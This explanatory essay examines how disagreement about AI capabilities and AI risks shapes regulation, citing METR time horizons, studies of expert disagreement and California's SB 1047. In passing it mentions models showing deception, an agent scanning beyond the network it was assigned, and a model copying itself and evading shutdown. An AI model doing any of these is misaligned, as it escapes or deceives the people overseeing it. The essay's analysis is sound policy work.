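# Policy design under disagreement about AI capabilities and AI risks

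## What do capability, risk and regulation mean in this debate?

Governments have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while their advisers disagree about what the technology will be able to do and how much harm it could cause. Most of the argument concerns general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company trains such a model once, at great expense, and millions of people then use it for anything from homework to software engineering. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that make the model work) so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model.

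Scepticism in this debate can be about capability or risk. A capability sceptic thinks that AI cannot do some particular thing, or will not be able to within the period a policy covers. A risk sceptic thinks that serious harm is unlikely even if AI can do it. A person may hold either view without the other, and the two views may not support the same policies. Someone who doubts that a capability will ever arrive may or may not have a reason to oppose a rule aimed at it.

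### From capability to harm

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it to do so. A model that fails when an amateur types in one question may succeed when an engineer gives it tools, better instructions and several tries, so one person's failed attempt is weak evidence that a capability is missing. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, builds this effort into its tests. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first choose the software that connects a model to its tools and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the real test, in which the model makes six independent attempts at each task.

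Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Several things have to happen before a capability turns into harm. The system can do something dangerous. Someone has access to it. That person misuses it, or the system malfunctions in the course of ordinary work. The defences that ought to contain the damage fail, and harm follows. The probability of harm is then a product:

P(harm) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(M | C, A) × P(F | C, A, M)

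Here C means that the capability exists, A that someone has access, M that misuse or malfunction occurs, and F that the defences fail. The upright bar means "given". The formula only organises these factors, and it treats what might be thousands of attempts as one event. But it shows where people can disagree without noticing.

Most large programs contain flaws that let attackers break in, so a tool that finds these flaws is useful to both the program's owner and attackers. Suppose two officials, Ruth and Daniel, agree that a new model finds serious flaws in common software. Ruth expects criminals to be using it within a year, through stolen accounts or an open-weight copy. Daniel expects the developer to screen its customers, and rivals to take longer to catch up. Ruth thinks plenty of people will try an attack. Daniel replies that an attacker who has found a flaw still has to write code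 that exploits it, get in unnoticed and make some money. When they consider defences, Ruth thinks of a hospital that takes months to install a fix, and Daniel thinks of a software company that runs the model on its own code before anyone else does.

In a made-up example, both officials set P(C) at 1. Ruth gives the later steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the chance of harm 36%. Daniel gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, which makes it 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 36 before they have discussed how bad the harm would be, and no further test of what the model can do would bring them closer. The harm also doesn't require ill will. An AI agent that checks a company's network for flaws, and carries on into somebody else's network, could do the same damage without anyone intending it.

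### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A highly capable model on a laptop with no network connection has very little power. The same model would have much more power if it were given the password to a bank's payment system, although its capability would be unchanged.

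The distinction matters because it offers a second place to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sequence in which rising capability leads to rising power, and rising power to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. They therefore focus on alignment, which means techniques for making a system act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would intervene earlier, when people decide what a system is allowed to access. Their tools, largely drawn from ordinary engineering, include audits before a system is used, monitoring afterwards, circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit, and the rule of "least privilege", which gives it access only to what its task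 requires.

Their optimism rests on the claim that organisations hand over consequential decisions slowly, and only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores the traffic laws, its owner switches it off before it is ever put in charge of a factory. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is more than two years old, a long time in this field, and it measured how much people used AI rather than how much they trusted it.

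The argument has two weak points. Probation works only if good behaviour under test predicts good behaviour later, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an important engineering problem, while people who fear superintelligence regard it as the whole difficulty. The argument is also much weaker for misuse than for accidents, because a criminal can give an open-weight model whatever power he has himself, without first persuading an institution such as a hospital to trust it. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on defences outside the model. They point out that a model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters, secure browsers and trained staff offer better protection.

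### The instruments

Governments regulated dangerous industries long before AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation as cases where companies competed by skimping on safety. They could do so because other people bore the cost and customers could not easily judge how safe a product was. Companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear the cost themselves. Most of the instruments available for regulating AI are the same ones governments have used before.

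| Instrument | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must publish or report facts about their models, such as safety plans, test results and serious incidents. | Mostly before harm |
| Testing and audit | The developer or an outside examiner checks a model, or the company's procedures, against a standard. | Before harm |
| Licensing | Nobody may build or sell a given kind of system without a permit, which the regulator can withdraw. | Before harm |
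| Bans | The law forbids a use, a kind of system or a line of development. | Before harm |
| Liability | Whoever causes harm pays the victim. Under a negligence rule they pay only if they were careless; under strict liability they pay however careful they were. | After harm |
| Compulsory insurance | A company must hold a policy that will cover the harm it causes. | The company buys it before harm; it pays out after |
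| Public spending on defences | The state pays for such things as software repair, disease surveillance and emergency services. | The state spends before harm; the benefit comes during and after |

Lawyers call duties that apply before any harm occurs *ex ante* regulation. The distinction between these duties and liability after harm is less sharp than it looks in the table. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so liability can change behaviour years before anybody sues. Licensing can also have effects after harm, because the regulator can revoke a licence once something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Cruise, a driverless-car company that lost its licence. They think this was a large part of why it fell behind its competitor Waymo.

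The instruments also act on different steps of the chain. A ban on training certain models targets the capability itself, while a licence can control access to it. Testing shows whether the capability exists but prevents nothing on its own. Liability affects how carefully developers and users behave. Public spending pays for defences and is the core of the strategy called resilience. Ruth and Daniel could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still want different laws. Legislators must also decide which models a duty covers, and several have used the amount of training computation as the test.

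### What AI systems can do in December 2026

METR's time horizon is the most familiar measure of progress. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes these professionals two hours. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, but models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR adds that the professionals resemble new hires or freelance contractors more than experienced employees who already know the project.

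When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks rather than measuring them, so the direction of the trend is more certain than the exact figures.

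Even specialists have trouble keeping their expectations current. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a statistical range of 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. November's work week is about 40 hours, and in January she had put the chance of a horizon longer than that at one in five, although the two numbers come from different sets of tasks.

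In mathematics, as in programming, a computer can often check the answer, which makes it easier to train models by trial and reward. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Models have since proved results that mathematicians had left open. The cybersecurity capability that Ruth and Daniel were discussing is also real. By 2025 Google had built language models into its fuzzing tools, which feed a program many odd inputs to see what breaks, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tools found potential security problems more effectively than traditional methods.

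Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that when the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, none met its standard for employees, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of capabilities.

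AI models now complete full-day programming jobs and prove theorems that no human had proved. In 2024 a person could reasonably doubt that they would do either. General doubt about "what AI can do" is therefore no longer informative. A capability sceptic now has to say which capability they doubt, and preferably at what level of reliability and in what setting.

Some sceptics name the specific capability they doubt. The author and investor Ramez Naam doubts that models can handle long research tasks in real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google, and requires success 80% of the time instead of half. By that standard, according to Faisal's account of his figures, the horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, where extrapolation from METR's chart would suggest roughly six and nine hours. In 2025,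 Narayanan and Kapoor questioned a different kind of capability, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

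## When people disagree about AI regulation, do they disagree about capability or about risk?

People who argue about AI regulation rarely say whether they disagree about AI's capabilities or its risks. A podcast guest who calls the risks overblown might mean that AI is weaker than its makers claim, or that people will keep control of it however capable it becomes. Listeners can't easily tell which, because speakers skip steps that seem obvious to them. Researchers have looked for these missing steps in recorded interviews and surveys, and in one case by having opponents argue with each other for eight weeks.

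### What opposed experts disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show that has hosted many AI researchers and executives. They first posted the study in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers episodes up to March 2026.

Language models did most of the analysis. They first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately identified the guest's conclusions in each summary and the premises behind them. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models also added premises that the guest had left unsaid, on the assumption that the guest intended a coherent argument. About three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one added premise.

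The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, which here means the risk that AI destroys humanity. Of these, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person, and used the models to classify whether one speaker could hold both. The models classified 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible, compared with 36.9% for conclusions about employment and 25.7% for conclusions about human relationships. This suggests that optimists and pessimists usually contradict each other about extinction but are often talking about different things when they seem to disagree about jobs.

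The models then listed the premises that clashed in each contradictory pair. They marked a clash as a root disagreement if it would remain even after the speakers settled all the others. The table lists the five types of premise, an example of each from the interviews, and each type's share of the root disagreements.

| Type of premise | Example | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
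| Causal: one thing brings about another | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages, as a spam filter does | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast: what will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual: what is or was the case | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | Contact with real people is preferable to contact with an AI | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
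| Definitional: what a term covers | Controlling a superintelligence for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

In the arguments about existential risk, 38.6% of the premises were factual, but facts accounted for only half that share of the root disagreements. Disagreements over values were also less common than expected from the number of evaluative premises. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the root disagreements. Optimists and pessimists disagree about what will happen next and what will cause it. They mostly accept the same account of present-day AI, and both think extinction would be terrible.

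The five types don't separate disagreements about capability from disagreements about risk. A forecast can be about what AI will be able to do or how governments will react, and a causal claim can be about how systems get smarter or whether guardrails hold. Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal arguments on each side and grouped them by hand under underlying questions, which come closer to separating the two. On existential risk, 56 chains of reasoning deal with how quickly decisive capability can emerge, 64 with whether developers can engineer a system's motives and keep control of it, and 28 with whether the danger lies in human misuse or in AI acting by itself.

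Capability is therefore a large part of the argument, but far from all of it. Pure capability scepticism, the claim that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, appears in only 10 chains. The counts are rough because they cover arguments rather than disagreements, and some arguments belong under two headings. For example, the most common pessimistic argument under capability, that technology is outpacing human oversight, is also about oversight.

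One pair of guests makes the method easier to judge. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led AI research at Meta for many years, concluded on the podcast that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development will keep them manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, concluded that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. The models found seven clashes between them and traced these to three roots:

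- **Pace.** LeCun expects developers to build a system as smart as a cat, then something smarter, adding guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and fall in with malevolent people.
- **Rogue systems.** LeCun thinks that good AI systems could be turned against bad ones. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second chance.
- **Precedent.** LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy thinks this history covers only the kind of mistake that people survive.

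The other four clashes follow from the disagreement about pace. One is about whether AI safety is more like the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, or more like perpetual motion, which is impossible.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how suddenly superintelligence would come and whether anyone could recover from a failure, but neither man's argument depends on superintelligence being impossible. LeCun does make one claim that is plainly sceptical about capability, that a language model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine or a library offers. It appears in none of the seven clashes, because Yampolskiy's argument doesn't touch on biological weapons. A legislator drafting a rule about biological risk could therefore resolve all seven without learning anything useful for that rule. The labels are also somewhat doubtful,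 since the models classed the disagreement about precedent as factual, although both men could accept the same history and differ only on whether it applies.

The study has other limits. One host, whose interests lean towards science and technology, chose all the guests. The method also pairs people who never spoke to each other, sometimes across years, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI in episode 367 and the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54. Two doctoral students checked the extraction and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but they compared the chains with the models' summaries rather than with the interviews. For the later steps, which decide the type of a clash and whether it is a root, the main evidence of reliability is how often the models agreed with one another. Finally, the three debates are about AI's effects, and we can't infer from a guest's view of those effects which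 laws the guest would support.

### Agreement about capability, disagreement about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had already tried a more laborious method. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

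They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction) and two specialists. All 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

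Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

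Yet the two groups, whose estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 150, agreed about capability, at least in the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive side of more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They resembled Ruth and Daniel, the two officials who accepted the same test result but disagreed about everything that came after it.

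The two groups agree a little less than those two numbers suggest. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of the disagreement. One is about capability, namely how long AI will take to surpass humans by a wide margin in every relevant field. The others are how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being, the median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and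 40% for the concerned.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and give some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. She would raise her estimate to 3.37% if it appeared and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Her expected estimate is still 1%, but either result would change it. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. Progress in many commonly discussed capabilities was an even weaker crux.

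These results give little reason to expect the dispute to fade as everyone watches AI improve, although they come from 22 people chosen because they disagreed, in the spring of 2023. Forecasts of capability have already been wrong without settling much. In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected 2030, but it did so in 2025.

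Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the groups disagree about something deeper than AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Koçak and colleagues cite the experiment to support their view that the conflict is over causes and forecasts rather than morals. But they acknowledge that their five types of premise don't cover disputes about what counts as good evidence. When the investor Marc Andreessen objected on the podcast that arguments for existential risk are untestable, they classified his disagreement with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as "evaluative", alongside disagreements about what is good.

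### Economists and the newer panels

Economists show a similar pattern when they forecast AI's economic effects. Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement over these effects was "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this idea in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) by asking about capability and consequences separately. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. They then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

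The variance of the forecasts then splits into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of American GDP growth to 2030, the split is:

100% = 78.7% + 4.9% + 16.1% + 0.3% (approximately)

The first two terms measure each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario and about which scenario will occur. Only the last two measure disagreement between people. The 16.1% comes from economists who expect different growth from the same level of capability, and the 0.3% from economists who expect different levels of capability. On this measure, about 98% of the disagreement is about the effects of a given level of capability.

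I'd hesitate to carry that figure over to other debates, and the arithmetic explains why.

The economists' median forecast of growth was 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, so even a big disagreement about capability hardly changes the growth forecast. An economist who gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance instead of 7% raises her forecast by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Capability would matter far more to the forecast of someone who thinks rapid progress would multiply growth tenfold. Karger and colleagues add that two people may have imagined different capabilities under the label "rapid", in which case the 16.1% includes some disagreement about capability.

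Similar forecasts didn't lead to similar policy views either. The public's growth forecasts differed only modestly from the economists', yet 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. All six policies in the survey were economic, such as retraining and a tax on heavy computing, so the result doesn't directly apply to safety rules.

Experts and superforecasters now differ little in their forecasts of AI capability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. If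 it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters expect AI to reach 80% reliability by 2028 on software tasks that take a person eight hours, two years earlier than experts do. Superforecasters made up most of the sceptics in 2023, but the newer figures cover timing and general impact, so they don't show whether the gap over extinction has also narrowed.

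Members of the public on the same panel had lower expectations of AI's capabilities but were also more pessimistic about its effects, so doubt about what AI can do evidently doesn't make people relaxed about it. Their median date for the eight-hour tasks was 2037. Only 42.0% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

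### Where the two beliefs go together

Among AI researchers, capability and risk seem harder to separate. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sought to explain why Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% while LeCun put it at effectively zero. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements, slightly shortened, bear on this section's question.

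| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
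| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers expected more of current methods than their colleagues did, and also worried more. Field describes two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. But the most strongly correlated statements are about whether AI will have goals of its own, whether people can switch it off and how large the risk is, and they don't include the statement about existing methods. Even here, beliefs about control seem to define the clusters more than beliefs about capability do.

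The table also shows that 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should still be concerned about them.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. He concludes that better explanation would help. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against this. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the opposing case well, but hardly changed their views. Perhaps people who find the danger implausible don't read about it. Field's sample is also limited. Only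 about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people.

### What public surveys measure

To separate the public's doubts about AI's capability from their doubts about its risk, a survey would have to ask the same people what they expect AI to do, how much harm they expect from it and which rules they want. Several surveys cover part of this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with four questions on attitudes, none of them about capability: whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation, and whether countries should cooperate at some cost to their sovereignty. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) models how Germans' attitudes in 2023 depended on one another, and cites earlier evidence that support for regulation varies with people's beliefs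 about AI's effects on society, their exposure to information and their politics.

The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) treats capability and harm separately. Many respondents thought human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence were each more than 20 years away. Nearly half belonged to a group that was mostly optimistic and only modestly concerned. The next largest group expected medical advances, but also mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence.

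Questions about bans show why surveys need to separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for banning the development of AI that is smarter than humans. A respondent who thinks such a system is impossible might support the ban, because they would lose nothing by it, or oppose it as pointless. Someone who thinks the system is coming and will be wonderful would also oppose it. The pollster can't tell these two opponents apart without knowing what each expects. Karger and colleagues come closest to a full set of questions, since they asked members of the public about capability, effects and policy, but the policy questions covered only economic policy.

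### Four positions and the people who hold them

If expected capability decided people's views on regulation, two of the four possible combinations would be empty. All four have well-known defenders.

| | Wants strong rules | Opposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Expects very powerful AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Marc Andreessen |
| Doubts that current methods will lead to it | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Yann LeCun |

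Yudkowsky expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, and in a 2023 article for *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. People normally master a technology through trial and error, but he thinks a failed attempt to control a superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

Andreessen also expects a great deal from AI, and his scepticism is almost entirely about its risks. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he predicts that every child will have an AI tutor and every scientist an AI assistant. He regards AI as code that people write, own and control. He thinks it has no wants of its own, and that the idea of it deciding to kill anyone is a category error. He thinks new restrictions would protect the largest companies from start-ups and help China take the lead.

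LeCun thinks today's kind of language model will not reach human-level intelligence. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that the debate about existential risk was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He thinks rules on research and development would hold back open work and entrench a few large companies, but he objects much less to rules on particular applications. He is also sceptical about the risks, as he made clear in his podcast argument about guardrails, so his opposition doesn't rest on his view of capability alone.

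Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, are more dismissive of the technology than LeCun. In *The AI Con* (2025) they treat most talk of machine intelligence as hype that helps companies sell products and escape blame. They still want strict rules, because they see people being hurt already. In a 2023 *Scientific American* article they listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. For them, low capability is part of the case for regulation, because some of these harms happen when a system is bad at its job. A face-recognition program that confuses two men can lead police to jail the wrong one, and a more capable program would make that mistake less often.

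They and Yudkowsky would still struggle to write a bill together. He wants to stop the training of systems that they don't believe are coming, and their rules on discrimination and surveillance would do nothing to prevent the outcome he fears. The people in the "wants strong rules" column therefore want different rules, and LeCun doesn't fit neatly in the other column because he tolerates rules on applications.

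People with opposing forecasts can also favour similar policies. Narayanan and Kapoor have written about measures that both camps support, in a joint text with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

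## Does doubting what AI can do give a reason to reject rules aimed at it?

LeCun shares Bender and Hanna's doubts about current methods but not their wish for strict rules, so doubt about capability needs help from other beliefs before it tells anyone how to vote on a bill. The argument usually comes in a very short form: AI cannot do X, so the law should leave X alone. X might be guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. With the unspoken premises put back, the argument looks like this:

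1. AI cannot do X, and will not be able to while the rule is in force.
2. A rule aimed at X does good only if AI can do X.
3. The rule costs something even if AI never can.
4. So the rule does more harm than good.

The argument that a rule aimed at X is unnecessary because AI can't do X is valid, but people who make it have usually defended only the claim that today's models can't do X. Forecasts about later models have a poor record. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it reached that level in 2025. A rule aimed at X can also have other benefits. For example, a duty to protect a model from theft is useful even if the model could never hurt anyone. The rule might also cost very little.

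A sceptic who opposes rules because AI cannot yet do dangerous things, rather than because it never will, must also assume that lawmakers can wait for the evidence and still act in time. The policy writer Dean Ball made a similar argument against a Californian bill in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He accepted that AI might become so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing would be irresponsible, and that the bill would then be among the lightest ways of dealing with the danger. But he wrote that this was "manifestly not the world we live in today" and that policy should react to known facts. He also had many complaints about the drafting, but much of his case was about timing and who should bear the burden of proof.

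### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill was about future models, since no AI system had used that much computation as of May 2024, as Weil (2024) pointed out in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*.

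Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other similarly serious harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

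El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises recent predictions of human extinction or obsolescence, and traces them to the idea that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. A reader could reject every step of that argument and still expect somebody to use a model to shut down a power grid, since that doesn't require superintelligence.

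Most of the bill's duties applied to every covered model, whether or not it was dangerous. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Every year, it had to review the protocol, send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

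Other duties grew with the danger. The developer had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These duties would have required very little of a developer whose model had no dangerous capabilities.

Under an earlier draft, a developer who could give reasonable assurance that a model lacked hazardous capabilities would have qualified for a "limited duty exemption" from most of the safety requirements, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* attacked even this exemption as a form of the precautionary principle, because developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The final text has no such exemption, so a developer convinced that its model was harmless would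 still have had to write the plan and pay for the audit.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 had little to do with doubting AI. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation, when smaller specialised ones might prove equally dangerous or worse, and he thought this could give the public a false sense of security. His worry about small models makes him, if anything, less sceptical about AI's capabilities than the people who drafted the bill. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI's capabilities were heading, but he accepted that there was a problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a major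 catastrophe before acting. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later.

### Could the state sue before anyone was hurt?

How strongly a sceptic should object to a liability rule depends on when the state can use it. The final text allowed the Attorney General to bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter", and the remedies included an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop) without any condition that harm had occurred. The Attorney General could therefore have sued a company that trained a covered model without writing a safety protocol, even if nobody had been hurt. This contradicts Consumer Watchdog's report that, after the late amendments, the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after an event.

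Fines on developers for breaking the safety duties were harder to get, because the violation had to have caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or to pose an imminent risk to public safety. The harm did not have to reach $500 million, and as the clause was worded, a single death caused by a violation would have been enough. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that only just cost enough to be covered, that meant $10 million and $30 million. The text also allowed smaller fines, without requiring any harm, on auditors and on companies that rented out very large computing clusters without checking their customers.

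In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz reads the clause in much the same way. He supported the bill and considered the limit on fines a big concession to its critics. He thought the state could still win an injunction before any harm occurred, but only in a serious case.

### Aaronson's argument and Neil's reply

In his blog post *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the bill while it awaited Newsom's decision. He had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. In the comments, one sceptic insisted that language models only put text and images on a screen, and asked for a single example of how that could be dangerous.

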